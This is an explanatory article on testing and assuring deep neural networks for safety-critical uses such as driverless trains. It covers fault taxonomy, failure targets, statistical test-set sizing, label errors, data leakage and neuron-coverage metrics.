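# Testing, troubleshooting and hardening deep neural networks for safety-critical use

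## What counts as a fault in a neural network, and why ordinary software testing falls short

A deep neural network is a computer program whose behaviour comes mainly from numbers fitted to examples. Programmers write the code that fits these numbers, but nobody writes the rule the network uses to tell a person from a signal post. These networks detect obstacles for cars and trains, advise pilots and mark suspicious spots in medical scans, and a wrong or late answer can injure someone. Testing a network means looking for its wrong answers, troubleshooting means finding what caused them, and hardening means changing the network or the equipment around it so that bad inputs, bad data or a failing chip do less harm. Most of the methods come from older software and hardware engineering, and some work poorly on neural networks.

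### Layers, weights and training

A network consists of layers of neurons, and a neuron is only a small sum. It takes the numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products together and adds one more number, the bias. An activation function then reshapes the total. The most common one, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, keeps a positive total and replaces a negative one with zero:

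output = max(0, bias + weight₁ × input₁ + weight₂ × input₂ + …)

*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) gives a toy network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, two outputs, and all biases set to zero. The weights from the first input to the first hidden layer are 4, 0 and −1, and those from the second input are 1, −2 and 1. For the input (0, 1), the first hidden layer's sums are 1, −2 and 1, which the ReLU turns into the activations 1, 0 and 1. The second hidden layer's sums are then 3, −2 and 8, and its activations are 3, 0 and 8. The output layer computes two more sums without the ReLU, and the larger one decides the label. A real image classifier does the same thing with millions of weights.

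Training sets the weights, starting from more or less random values. The training program runs labelled examples through the network, measures how far the outputs are from the labels, and slightly adjusts every weight in the direction that shrinks the gap, repeating these steps many times. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, compares the result to a highly complex regression model, a curve fitted through data. After training, the weights normally stay fixed, and running the network on new inputs is called inference.

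### An invented train

The running example is a hypothetical driverless train. A camera at the front delivers ten frames a second. For each frame, a neural network detects and locates anything blocking the track ahead, and separate software can then apply the brakes. At 100 kilometres an hour, the train travels nearly three metres between frames.

*Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) describes a component of a planned driverless regional train, a network that marks every pixel of a camera image as track or not track. The component belongs to safe.trAIn, a research project that set out to build a safety argument for such a train. *Towards a safe MLOps Process for the Continuous Development and Safety Assurance* (2023), from the same project, reports that nobody had a general way of assuring safety on unrestricted track. For slow freight trains, *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle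 Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) analyses a design with three independent modules and a voter. The standard to beat is a human driver, whose performance also needs measuring. *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains* (Tagiew and Balaji, 2025) provides 711 measurements of drivers' reaction times and distances to the obstacle. These measurements matter for approval because European rules allow a simpler route for a system with functions and interfaces similar to those of the driver it replaces.

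### Fault, error, failure

Dependability engineers distinguish between faults, errors and failures. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives the usual definitions. A fault is the cause of an error, an error is an incorrect part of the system's internal state, and a failure is a departure from correct service. A fault is active when it produces an error and dormant until then.

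Suppose a stray particle flips the sign bit of one stored weight in the toy network, changing it from −2 to +2. This changed bit is the fault. It has no effect on the input (1, 0), because the damaged weight is multiplied by zero. With the input (0, 1), the first layer's activations become 1, 2 and 1 instead of 1, 0 and 1, and the second layer's become 0, 10 and 16 instead of 3, 0 and 8. These wrong values are the error. If the larger output is still the right one, the label stays the same and users notice nothing, but if the label changes, the network has failed.

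Whether an event counts as a failure depends on where one draws the system boundary. If a train's neural network misses a person, the network has failed, but for the train as a whole the miss is still an internal error that a second sensor may catch. *Strategy to Increase the Safety of a DNN-based Perception for HAD Systems* (2020), on highly automated driving, stresses that not every error leads to a failure. Its list of error types includes some that an accuracy score doesn't measure, such as an unreliable confidence estimate or an answer that takes too long. Definitions also differ between standards. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) follows an international vocabulary standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765, in which an error can be a human action and a fault is the manifestation of an error, nearly the reverse of the order used here.

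A death in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 shows the whole chain from cause to accident. A test car of Uber's self-driving group hit a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The accident report of the US National Transportation Safety Board, the NTSB, reconstructs the last seconds from the car's own records:

| Seconds before impact | Classified as | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none; not on the car's path |
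| 5.2 | other | static |
| 4.2 | vehicle | static |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | vehicle and other by turns | static and next lane by turns |
| 2.6 | bicycle | static |
| 1.5 | other | static, partly on the car's path |
| 1.2 | bicycle | on the car's path |

The faults were in the design, which made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk and discarded an object's tracking history whenever its classification changed. The errors were the wrong classifications and, more seriously, the wrong predicted paths, because each change of classification left the software with no record of the woman's earlier movement. The failure was that the car did not brake for her. By 1.2 seconds before impact, avoiding her would have taken harder braking than the design allowed, so the software waited one second, a delay its designers had specified to limit false alarms, and then began to slow the car gradually.

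The system made its first detection about 110 metres away. Based on the software's own braking limits, a car travelling at 44 miles an hour can stop in under 50 metres. Two safeguards might have prevented the collision, but neither did. The operator had been looking down for most of the last six seconds, and Uber's system switched off Volvo's factory emergency braking whenever it was driving. In Volvo's later simulations, which assumed perfect sensors, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations. The self-driving system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip.

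### Where faults enter

Some faults enter through the training code and its settings. Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues (2019), in *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems*, point out that even bug-free code can produce a faulty network if someone misconfigures the training or uses unrepresentative examples. They went through 1,059 bug reports, code changes and forum questions and found 149 that concerned faults specific to deep learning. Interviews with 20 researchers and practitioners gave them 226 more. The larger number from interviews suggests that many training and data faults never show up in a bug tracker, so a team that searches only its code history will miss them.

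Data faults include wrong labels and missing types of examples. If labellers marked track workers in orange vests as signalling equipment in the train's pictures, the training program will fit the network to those labels just as it does to correct ones. If the pictures were all taken in summer, the network may make mistakes in winter even though the code shows no error.

Live inputs are harder to classify. Low sun, snow on the lens or a deliberately altered sign may cause a wrong answer, but only if the network has a weakness to them. Avižienis and colleagues state the general rule that an external fault does harm only where an internal fault, called a vulnerability, lets it in. This helps engineers, who can often change the weakness more easily than they can prevent the external faults.

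Engineers usually convert a trained network before deploying it. To fit it onto a small, fast chip, they usually replace its 32-bit numbers with 8-bit ones, and they commonly accept the result if overall accuracy holds. Rane (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, compared individual decisions instead. All 34 strict 32-bit conversions reproduced every decision of the original network. On images, the four 8-bit conversions that kept accuracy level changed between 2.4% and 4.1% of decisions. In one of them, on a widely used image classifier, conversion corrected 102 of the original's mistakes and introduced 114 new ones among 7,854 images, so accuracy fell by only 0.15 percentage points. Most of the changed decisions had been close calls for the original network, such as a dog it rated 14% likely to be a golden retriever and 12% likely to be a cocker spaniel. On a railway, the close calls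 would presumably include people who are far away or half-hidden. Other 8-bit conversions severely reduced accuracy, which is easy to spot.

Hardware can also introduce faults after development is finished. A transient fault, such as one caused by a particle strike, corrupts a value once without damaging the circuit, while a permanent fault, such as one caused by wear, remains. Either can cause silent data corruption, a wrong result with no error signal.

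The remaining faults are in the system around the network, and better recognition may not fix them. In April 2026 an empty Waymo robotaxi came to a flooded stretch of a 40-mile-an-hour road, detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. The company recalled the driving systems of 3,791 vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a filing with the US road-safety regulator. The interim remedy used weather-related controls and changed maps to narrow the operational domain, the stated conditions in which the system may work, and left detection unchanged. A second Waymo filing that summer, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), concerned cars that drove at speed into freeway construction zones. It attributes this to wrongly prioritising the avoidance of other hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone".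 Such ambiguity is typical, because a fault in perception and a fault in planning can look exactly alike from the outside.

### What testers lose

Much of a system that contains a neural network is ordinary software, and ordinary tests work on that part but fall short on the network itself. Humbatova and colleagues sampled 100 fixes and bug reports from deep-learning projects and found that 97 were about generic programming bugs.

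Testers of conventional software start with a specification, such as "brake if the obstacle is closer than the stopping distance", and can check the program against it line by line. No one can write a comparable rule for deciding whether a million pixel values show a person. In *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025) describe the decision logic as implicit in the network's structure and parameters, so reading the code shows how the network does its arithmetic but not what makes it classify an image as a person.

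Without such a rule, testers need some other way to decide whether an output is right, which they call the test oracle. *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* (2026) describes the absence or unreliability of an oracle, the "oracle problem", as a central challenge for machine learning components. For the train, the oracle is a person who looks at a frame and marks the obstacles. One hour of driving yields 36,000 frames, which would take 600 hours to label at a minute each. People also make mistakes. Suppose that in 10,000 frames the labellers get 100 wrong and the network gets 50 wrong, with no overlap. The test will show 150 apparent failures, two thirds of them caused by the labellers. Where both make the same mistake, the test passes. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) makes the general point that every test run relies on the oracle without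 checking it, so the oracle's faults go unnoticed.

Neural networks often have too many possible inputs to test them all. A greyscale picture of only 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades, can take more than 10 to the power of 24,000 forms. Conventional programs often have huge input spaces too, but testers can divide those inputs into classes that the program should treat alike and try a few from each. Coverage criteria, the rules for which parts of a program a test set must exercise, rest on a similar idea. The idea is shaky for networks because a correct answer on one input is weak evidence that the network will handle similar inputs correctly. A change too small for a person to notice can make a network classify a picture of a panda as a gibbon.

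In conventional code, a mismatch between actual and expected output indicates a bug. *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) notes that a misclassification does not necessarily indicate one, since no network is guaranteed to get everything right. Testers have to consider how often the network is wrong and on which inputs. Wiesbrock illustrates this with a network that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs, so its measured accuracy depends on the mix of animals in the test set. With 900 cats and 100 dogs, accuracy is 94%. With 100 cats and 900 dogs, it is 86%. With Germany's ratio of about four cats to three dogs, it would be 90.7%.

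Even a reliable error rate doesn't show whether the errors are isolated or consecutive. Wiesbrock suggests that one misclassification in 10,000 might well be satisfactory. At ten frames a second, that means one wrong frame about every 17 minutes on average. An isolated error lasts only a tenth of a second, but if a hundred consecutive frames show the same man in the same odd posture and all are misclassified, the train fails to detect him for ten seconds.

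When a neural network fails a test, there is no faulty line of code to correct. Wiesbrock concludes that bug fixing in the classical sense is impossible for such systems. This is true, though engineers do retrain and edit networks to fix faults. But the same weights serve every input, so a change that corrects the output for one image may introduce errors on others.

### When stopping is safe

How a system should respond to a fault depends on whether it can reach a safe state. A fail-safe system stops safely, while a fail-operational system has to keep working.

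The train can be fail-safe because once it stops, it can no longer run into anything, and railway signalling keeps the next train out of the occupied section behind it. If the camera stops producing images or the network's output arrives late, the software can brake first and leave the diagnosis for later. Braking is nearly always the right response to doubt, but there are exceptions, such as a fire on a train in a tunnel. Needless stops also reduce availability, the fraction of time the train can do its job.

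Popa (2026) reports in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* that two Teslas came to a complete stop in live freeway lanes in October 2025, one in Florida and one in Arizona, with driver assistance verified as engaged. Other vehicles hit both cars from behind, and both drivers died. Tesla redacted the crash narratives as confidential, so the public does not know why the cars stopped.

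An aircraft can abandon a take-off while it is still slow enough, but once airborne it cannot just stop. It needs lift and control until it lands, perhaps hours later. If the flight depends on a function that a network performs, switching the network off is safe only when another system or the crew can take over at once and fly the aircraft to a landing.

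## Setting a failure target and building a test set that can check it

How often a network may fail depends on the consequences of failure, so engineers start with the accidents it could cause. They set a tolerable hazard rate, the number of dangerous events they will accept per hour of operation, and divide it among the parts of the system. The network's share is its failure target.

### From accidents to a number for the network

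Gleirscher and colleagues do this calculation for slow driverless freight trains. They accept one undetected obstacle in ten million hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour, reasoning that a freight train endangers fewer people than a passenger train. To convert this hourly rate into a probability of missing each obstacle, they assume that an obstacle, or a period of badly degraded camera data, occurs twice a day. Dividing 10⁻⁷ by 2/24 gives 1.2 × 10⁻⁶, so the detection equipment as a whole may miss about one obstacle in 830,000.

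No single camera network comes close to the target. Gleirscher and colleagues assume a miss rate of 4% and reach it by combining detectors. Each module pairs a neural network with conventional image processing and reports an obstacle if either one finds it, so the module misses 0.04 × 0.04, or 0.16%, of obstacles. The probability that three modules all miss the same obstacle is 0.0016³. At two encounters a day, this gives 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ misses per hour, almost 300 times lower than the target.

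These multiplications hold only if the parts miss different obstacles. Suppose one in a thousand of a module's misses is an obstacle that all three modules miss, such as a grey tarpaulin on grey ballast. The shared misses alone then come to 2/24 × 0.0016 × 0.001, or 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, so the design fails its target. Gleirscher and colleagues propose a statistical check on whether the two channels in a module rely on the same pixels. The check is useful, but two channels can use different pixels and still both miss the tarpaulin.

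If the invented train has the same hazard rate and the same two encounters a day, but also has a laser scanner that misses 1% of the obstacles the network has missed, the network may miss 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ ÷ 0.01, or about one obstacle in 8,300. Rounded to the safe side, the target is one in 10,000, or 0.01%. The scanner's 1% has to hold for the obstacles the network misses, which are probably harder to detect than average.

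Thomas and Conrad (2025), in *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains*, find that published analyses partly disagree on which hazard rate to start from. No accepted code of practice covers safety-critical networks yet, and existing driverless metros are poor references because they run on protected track. Comparison with a human driver gives very different results depending on the assumptions. In a simple analysis, drivers make one error in a thousand hours, while newer work suggests they can avoid only 30% of collisions with obstacles even in good visibility. The safe.trAIn project chose a 1% chance of failure per demand, a hundred times looser than the invented train's target.

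A miss-rate target also needs a target for false alarms, because a network that reports an obstacle in every frame would have a miss rate of zero. If the train braked at every false alarm, even one in 10,000 frames would make it brake needlessly three or four times an hour.

### Turning the operational domain into data requirements

A failure rate means little without the operating conditions it applies to. For fully automated trains, DIN's *Specification of Operational Design Domain in Rail*, a German technical rule, provides a common vocabulary for describing these conditions. Written conditions are also useful after release because, as *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out, engineers can compare live data with the stated limits and notice when the data drifts outside them.

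The hard part is translating a description of the world into a description of images. In *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?*, Cappi, Cohen and colleagues (2024) do this for a network that finds the runway during a landing. They begin with six ranges for the aircraft's position and attitude, such as a distance of 0.08 to 3 nautical miles from the aiming point and up to 4 degrees to either side. They then narrow the domain to suit the network, requiring a single, fully visible runway with standard markings in the approach path. They also limit the domain to clear daylight because their image generator could not produce bad weather, though a second simulator later removed that limit. Such narrowing is legitimate as long as something switches the system off outside the domain. Otherwise, the system could still run in bad weather without having been tested in it.

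Cappi and colleagues use the ranges to calculate where a runway can appear in the picture and how large it can be. The same geometry applies to the train. At 100 kilometres an hour, with a deceleration of 0.8 metres per second squared, it needs about 480 metres to stop. If the network has ten seconds to spot a person before the train must brake, the person is between 760 and 480 metres away during that time. Through a lens with a focal length of 5,000 pixels, someone 1.7 metres tall appears 11 to 18 pixels high, so testing the network on pedestrians photographed across a street would show almost nothing about how well it does this task.

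Cappi and colleagues then state four requirements for the data. Its source must suit the purpose, which matters most for synthetic images. The data must be complete, covering the whole domain, and representative, with each condition in the right proportion. The labels must be accurate. Thomas and Conrad describe how to make such requirements easier to check by splitting the domain into many "micro" domains, each with its own training data and tests. An example of a micro domain is a person on a curve at dusk in rain.

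How finely to split is a matter of judgement. Wiesbrock suggests dividing until the failure rate is likely to be the same throughout each class, but concedes that testers can hardly do this systematically. The number of classes also grows fast. Five kinds of weather, four times of day, three track layouts, six obstacle types and three distances make 1,080 combinations.

### Why 30,000 clean tests

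Suppose the network misses each obstacle with probability p, independently of the others. It passes one test with probability 1 − p, and n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which for small p is very nearly e^(−np). By convention, testers rule out any value of p that would give a clean run less than 5% of the time. The borderline is e^(−np) = 0.05, and since the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3, this gives

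upper bound on p ≈ 3/n

If a network goes through 30,000 encounters without a miss, its miss rate is below one in 10,000, with 95% confidence. A target of 1% would need only 300 encounters. The 95% means that a network with a miss rate just above the target would still pass the test one time in twenty. It is not the probability that this particular network meets the target.

One miss raises the bound to about 4.7/n and two raise it to about 6.3/n, so the train would need 47,000 or 63,000 encounters respectively. Before testing, the team has to fix the size of the test and the number of misses it will tolerate. If it keeps testing until the results look good, the 5% chance of error no longer holds.

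Good networks can fail this test too. A network that misses one obstacle in 20,000, twice as good as required, has only a 22% chance of getting through 30,000 encounters without a miss. At one in 100,000, the chance is 74%. Developers therefore need either a network that is much better than required or a much larger test. If they retrain after a miss, they have a new network and must restart the test with fresh cases.

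### One failure in a billion hours

By the same calculation, checking a target of one failure in a billion hours would take three billion hours without a failure. That is 342,000 years for one train running day and night, or 342 years for a thousand trains.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) made this argument about conventional flight software at NASA. Its example is a program that receives ten inputs a second, like the train's network, and is allowed a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour flight, or 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. At that rate, with ten copies under test at once, the expected wait for one failure is about 114,000 years.

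Butler and Finelli also examined the obvious ways around this problem. One is to extrapolate from the way failures become rarer as programmers remove bugs. For one experimental program, the trend implied that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs, and that finding the last would take 340,000 years. Another is to run several independently written versions and multiply their failure probabilities. They argue that no experiment can establish independence at such low failure rates. The same difficulty applies to the three train modules. To show that fewer than one in a thousand of a module's misses is shared, testers would need to observe 3,000 misses with none shared. At a miss rate of 0.16%, that would take nearly 1.9 million encounters.

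A third option is to test faster than real time, which faster computers have made more practical. Three billion hours at ten frames a second is about 10¹⁴ frames, which 10,000 chips handling 1,000 frames a second each could process in four months. But the test would still need 10¹⁴ new, varied frames of railway scenes, with the right answer known for each. Butler and Finelli already warned that judging the answers can take longer than running the program.

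Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). Someone who knows little about a system beforehand and sees it run for 1,000 hours without failure can give it only about an even chance of running another 1,000 without failure. Confidence grows roughly in proportion to the hours observed, so the same confidence about a billion hours would require about a billion failure-free hours, which nobody has.

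Modest targets can still be tested. Testing the train's one-in-10,000 target, for example, is expensive but possible. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all, and that they may miss chances to reduce risk if they never try.

### What prior evidence can add

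Testers can often reduce these large numbers by using Bayes' rule to combine new tests with earlier evidence, such as simulations, an earlier version's service record or results from a similar line. In the simplest version, the earlier evidence counts as extra failure-free tests. If the target requires 30,000 such tests and the earlier evidence is worth 20,000, testers need only 10,000 new ones.

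A more specific prior can reduce the testing needed by a suspiciously large amount. Suppose the engineers believe that their network is either good, missing one obstacle in 100,000, or bad, missing one in 1,000, with equal probability. A good network has a 95% chance of getting through 5,000 encounters without a miss, and a bad one has a 0.7% chance. If the network misses nothing in 5,000 encounters, the probability that it is good is therefore over 99%, after a sixth of the testing.

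The engineers had overlooked a third possibility, a mediocre network that misses one obstacle in 5,000. Such a network would produce the same clean run 37% of the time. If all three possibilities were equally likely at the start, the probability that the network is good is only 72% after the clean run. The earlier 99% came mostly from assuming that the network had to be either good or bad.

Prior evidence also weakens when a neural network is retrained or moved to another line, because a service record applies to one set of weights used in one set of conditions. For the billion-hour target, the prior would have to supply nearly all of the three billion hours, so the tests would hardly matter. Littlewood and Strigini likewise argue that a feasible amount of testing can justify such strong confidence only if one already had it before testing.

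### Frames are not independent trials

At ten frames a second, the train's camera records 30,000 frames in 50 minutes. Even if obstacles appeared throughout and the network missed none, this would not prove a miss rate below one in 10,000, because the 3/n bound assumes independent trials and frames taken a tenth of a second apart show nearly the same scene.

If each obstacle is in view for ten seconds, the 30,000 frames contain only 300 encounters. When the frames within an encounter succeed or fail together, the bound is 3/300, or 1%, a hundred times weaker than it looked. In less extreme cases, survey statisticians use a correction:

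effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of frames per encounter and ρ is the correlation between the results of two frames from the same encounter. With m = 100 and ρ = 0.5, the 30,000 frames provide about as much information as 594 independent frames. If the test produces no failures, every result is the same and ρ cannot be estimated, so the cautious choice is to count encounters instead of frames.

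This also fits the hazard better, since the train needs an alarm before the last point at which braking helps. The test then requires 30,000 encounters, or three million frames if testers use all 100 frames of each. At two encounters a day, a single train would take 41 years to collect them, and a fleet of 100 would take five months. Even encounters are not fully independent, because the same level crossing or track gang may appear many times. The runway images have a similar problem. Cappi and colleagues warn that thousands of images of one runway are too alike, while a few dozen leave out unusual cases.

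### Wrong labels

Everything so far assumes that the tester knows the right answer. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) checked this for ten widely used test sets. An algorithm used a trained network's predictions to flag doubtful labels, which people then reviewed. They estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average, and at least 6% in the validation set of ImageNet, the best-known collection of labelled photographs. Newer kinds of test also contain errors. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema and colleagues (2024) re-examined 5,700 questions from a standard exam for language models and estimated that 6.5% of the exam's questions contained an error.

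Suppose the train's labellers do much better and get only 1% wrong. In 30,000 recorded encounters, they have wrongly marked 300 as clear track. The network finds the obstacle in 285 of these, which produces 285 disagreements with the labels, compared with the three misses expected from a network exactly on target. The team can fix this by checking each disagreement and correcting the label.

In the other 15, both the labellers and the network overlooked the obstacle, so the test passes. If the network misses nothing else, the corrected test shows no misses in 30,000 and a bound of 0.01%, while the real miss rate is 15 in 30,000, or 0.05%, which is five times the target.

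Shared oversights of this kind are likely. The people who labelled the test set may also have labelled the training data, in which case the network has learned their habits. A person 11 pixels high is also hard for anyone to see, whereas Cappi and colleagues note that most runways in their images cover more than 25 by 25 pixels, enough for a human to recognise. Adding a second labeller helps less than expected, because both labellers struggle with the same dark figures. Someone would have to recheck 30,000 labels without making a mistake to show by spot checks that fewer than one in 10,000 is wrong.

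It is better to get the correct label from a source other than the image. Testers can put dummies at surveyed positions on and beside a test track, so that they know what is there before the camera records it. Synthetic images have the same advantage. For the runway network, software calculates the corners of the runway from the simulated camera's position. But success on synthetic images may not carry over to real ones. Zeller and Schnitzer (2025) report in *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems* that methods exist for dealing with inaccurate labels, but that safe.trAIn could not show that it had closed the gap between synthetic and real data.

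### Leakage and duplicates

Test data leaks when the network has been trained on it or on something very similar. This can easily happen by accident with video. If a script randomly assigns 80% of the train's video frames to training and 20% to testing, nearly every encounter will have frames in both sets. The network will then be tested on a frame of a man taken a tenth of a second from one it was trained on, and a high score may show only that it has memorized him.

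The remedy is to split the data at least by whole encounters rather than by frame. Splitting by whole journeys or stretches of line is better, because a network can also memorise a particular bridge.

Duplicates can end up in both the training and test sets even when no video has been split between them. In *Do We Train on Test Data?*, Barz and Denzler (2020) searched two popular collections of small images and found that 3.3% of the test images in one and 10% in the other had duplicates or near-duplicates in the training set. A file checksum finds exact copies. To find near-copies, engineers usually compare the activations that images produce in a trained network and look at the closest pairs. Duplicates within the test set inflate n without adding evidence.

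Test data can also leak through the developers. If they look at the failures, adjust the training and run the same test again, they gradually fit the network to that test. The 3/n bound then no longer applies, even if no test image entered the training set. A common precaution is to keep one test set sealed until the release decision and use another for everyday work.

### Missing conditions, and how to look for them

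Suppose 1% of the train's encounters with obstacles happen in snow, and the network misses 1% of those obstacles. Snow alone then accounts for one miss per 10,000 encounters (0.01 × 0.01), which is the entire allowance. A test set collected between April and October would contain no snow, so it would not reveal these misses.

A random sample of 30,000 encounters would include about 300 in snow, which even without a miss would only show that the miss rate in snow is below 1%. Testers can tighten that limit by deliberately collecting 3,000 snowy encounters. If the system misses nothing in them, the miss rate in snow is below 0.1%, and multiplying by snow's 1% share of encounters puts its contribution below a tenth of the allowance. Without this weighting, the extra snowy encounters would distort the overall miss rate. The weight should also match the line in question, since snow's contribution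 triples on a mountain route where it makes up 3% of encounters.

Wiesbrock proposes a way to obtain such weights for a whole operational domain. Experts estimate how often each condition occurs and how conditions depend on one another, such as snow on temperature, and software calculates the probability of each combination. Testers can then sample cases in proportion to these probabilities or use them to reweight existing results. Wiesbrock reports that even rough models did significantly better than the usual practice of covering combinations evenly. However, expert estimates will be weakest for rare conditions, which are often the dangerous ones.

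Engineers need to know what a data collection contains before they can identify its gaps. *Towards Safer Cities* (2026) describes a procedure for driving data in which engineers derive the scenarios to capture, analyse the existing recordings, derive the required conditions, and plan new recordings to fill the gaps. Weather archives and public maps can supply details that nobody noted during recording, with some loss of accuracy. For example, an archive may show that it rained in the district that afternoon, but not whether there were drops on the lens.

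Once every encounter is labelled with its conditions, the basic checks are simple. To check completeness, testers count the encounters in each class and look for classes that are empty or nearly empty. To check representativeness, they compare each class's share of the test set with its expected share. If snow should make up 5% of 10,000 encounters, they expect 500, with a standard deviation of about 22. A count of 300 is nine standard deviations too low, which can't be chance.

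Comparing the training and test sets requires an independent reference for the domain. Cappi and colleagues plot features such as the runway's size and position in the image, and find the two sets broadly similar. They also find that very few images show the runway close up. But they assume the test set represents the domain faithfully, and most of both sets came from the same generator, so a condition the generator never produced would be missing from both plots.

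For harder cases, engineers have tried many statistical tools. The MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024) reports on a two-year project for the European aviation regulator EASA, which counts controls on data selection and labelling among the evidence it expects for safety-related AI. The consortium identified more than fifteen factors that affect a dataset's completeness and representativeness. It tested methods on small practice datasets, then larger ones, and finally aviation tasks, including detecting damage in photographs of aircraft and collision avoidance for drones. The methods gave useful hints on tables of numbers and images, but nothing helpful on speech recordings.

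No tool isolated even a few of the factors, mainly because hardly any had been designed to measure completeness or representativeness directly, and experts had to interpret all the results. The consortium recommends using the written operational domain to decide which data to gather before collection, then using the network's errors after training to decide where to gather more. For example, if the train's network does badly on curves, the team should check whether curves are scarce in its data, and record new ones for both training and the next test.

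## Judging whether a test set is thorough enough

Counting frames by weather and track layout shows which situations a test set contains, but not how much of the network's behaviour those frames exercise. In conventional software, testers measure this with code coverage, the share of a program's lines or branches that run during the tests. This measure is useless for a neural network, because nearly every input runs the same operations. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, gave ten random inputs to each of fifteen networks and got 100% code coverage every time.

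### Counting active neurons

Pei and colleagues proposed counting neurons instead of lines. A neuron is covered if its output exceeds a threshold t for at least one test input:

neuron coverage = covered neurons / all neurons

The toy network from the start has six hidden neurons. With t = 0, the input (0, 1) gives activations of 1, 0 and 1 in the first hidden layer and 3, 0 and 8 in the second, so it covers four of the six neurons, or 67%. The input (0, −1) gives 0, 2 and 0 in the first layer and 0, 12 and 8 in the second, which covers the remaining two. The two tests together reach 100% coverage without any check that the outputs are correct. With t = 2, the same tests cover only three neurons, or 50%.

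Real networks behave similarly. At a threshold of 0.75, ten photographs covered at most 1.5% of the neurons in three large image classifiers. But when DeepXplore altered photographs until new neurons became active, it reached 100% coverage from 35 starting images in under a minute, excluding some layers whose neurons are very hard to activate.

Some evidence suggests that the measure reflects variety. In a digit classifier, each image activated about 84 neurons. Two images of the same digit shared 74 of these on average, compared with 46 for two images of different digits. So a test set with more kinds of object will tend to cover more neurons, though a tester could also count the kinds directly.

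### Finer measures

A single threshold ignores how high a neuron's output goes. Ma and colleagues, who introduced a set of measures called DeepGauge in 2018, recorded each neuron's lowest and highest output on the training data and divided this range into k equal sections. K-multisection neuron coverage, or KMNC, is the share of sections that the tests reach:

KMNC = sections reached / (k × number of neurons)

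Suppose a neuron's outputs ranged from 0 to 10 in training, and k = 5 divides that range into five equal sections. Tests that produce 1, 1.5 and 7 reach two of the five sections, or 40%. A related measure, strong neuron activation coverage, counts the neurons that at least one test pushes above their training maximum. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) describes these and several other measures, and provides a tool that reports them all.

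Kim, Feldt and Yoo took a different approach in 2019. Their surprise adequacy measures how far a test input's activations, usually in one late layer, are from those of the training data. It has two versions:

likelihood-based surprise = −log(density of training activations around the input's activations)

distance-based surprise = a / b

Here a is the distance from the input to the nearest training example of the class the network predicts, and b is the distance from that example to the nearest one of another class. If a frame is 3 units from a training image of a person, and that image is 6 units from the nearest image of a signal post, the surprise is 3/6, or 0.5. To measure surprise coverage, testers divide the range of surprise values into sections and count how many contain at least one test input.

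Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, set out eight requirements for a good measure. Among other things, it should use exact outputs instead of thresholds, reflect how neurons vary together, and need no settings from the user. Their own proposal, Neural Coverage or NLC, uses the covariance of each pair of neurons, which is large and positive when their outputs rise and fall together. A neuron's covariance with itself is its variance. For a layer of m neurons:

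NLC of the layer = (1/m²) × the sum of |covariance(i, j)| over all neurons i and j

The network's NLC is the sum over its layers. In one trial, Yuan and colleagues compared a real set of film reviews with a dummy set ten times as large, made by shuffling the words of only 100 texts. NLC was 1,280 for the real reviews and 133 for the dummies. KMNC gave the wrong ranking, with 7.7% for the real reviews and 12.1% for the dummies.

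### Does higher coverage mean more failures found?

Early studies seemed to show that coverage reflects how thorough a test set is, because it rose when researchers added adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered slightly to make the network err. But Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage* that the test sets had also grown. They started with 5,000 ordinary images and a k-multisection neuron coverage (KMNC) of 58.5%. Adding 5,000 adversarial images raised KMNC to 63.8%, but adding 5,000 more ordinary images instead raised it to 64.5%.

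They then compared test sets of equal size on nine network-dataset pairs. For each of the 29 combinations of a pair and a method of making adversarial examples, they built 500 test sets with different shares of adversarial examples and correlated coverage with that share. KMNC had at least a moderate positive correlation in one combination and a negative one in 13. For one steering network the correlation was −0.99, so the sets with the most adversarial examples had the lowest coverage. Strong neuron activation coverage was the best of the five measures that count neurons or sections, but it reached a moderate correlation in only five combinations.

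Surprise coverage did better. The likelihood-based version had a moderate to very strong correlation for five of the nine pairings, the most encouraging result for any coverage measure in the study. But the user has to choose an upper limit on surprise to exclude irrelevant inputs, and the result depends heavily on that limit. When Chen and colleagues lowered it to cut off roughly the most surprising tenth of inputs, the correlation for a digit classifier fell from 0.91 to −0.21 with one type of adversarial example.

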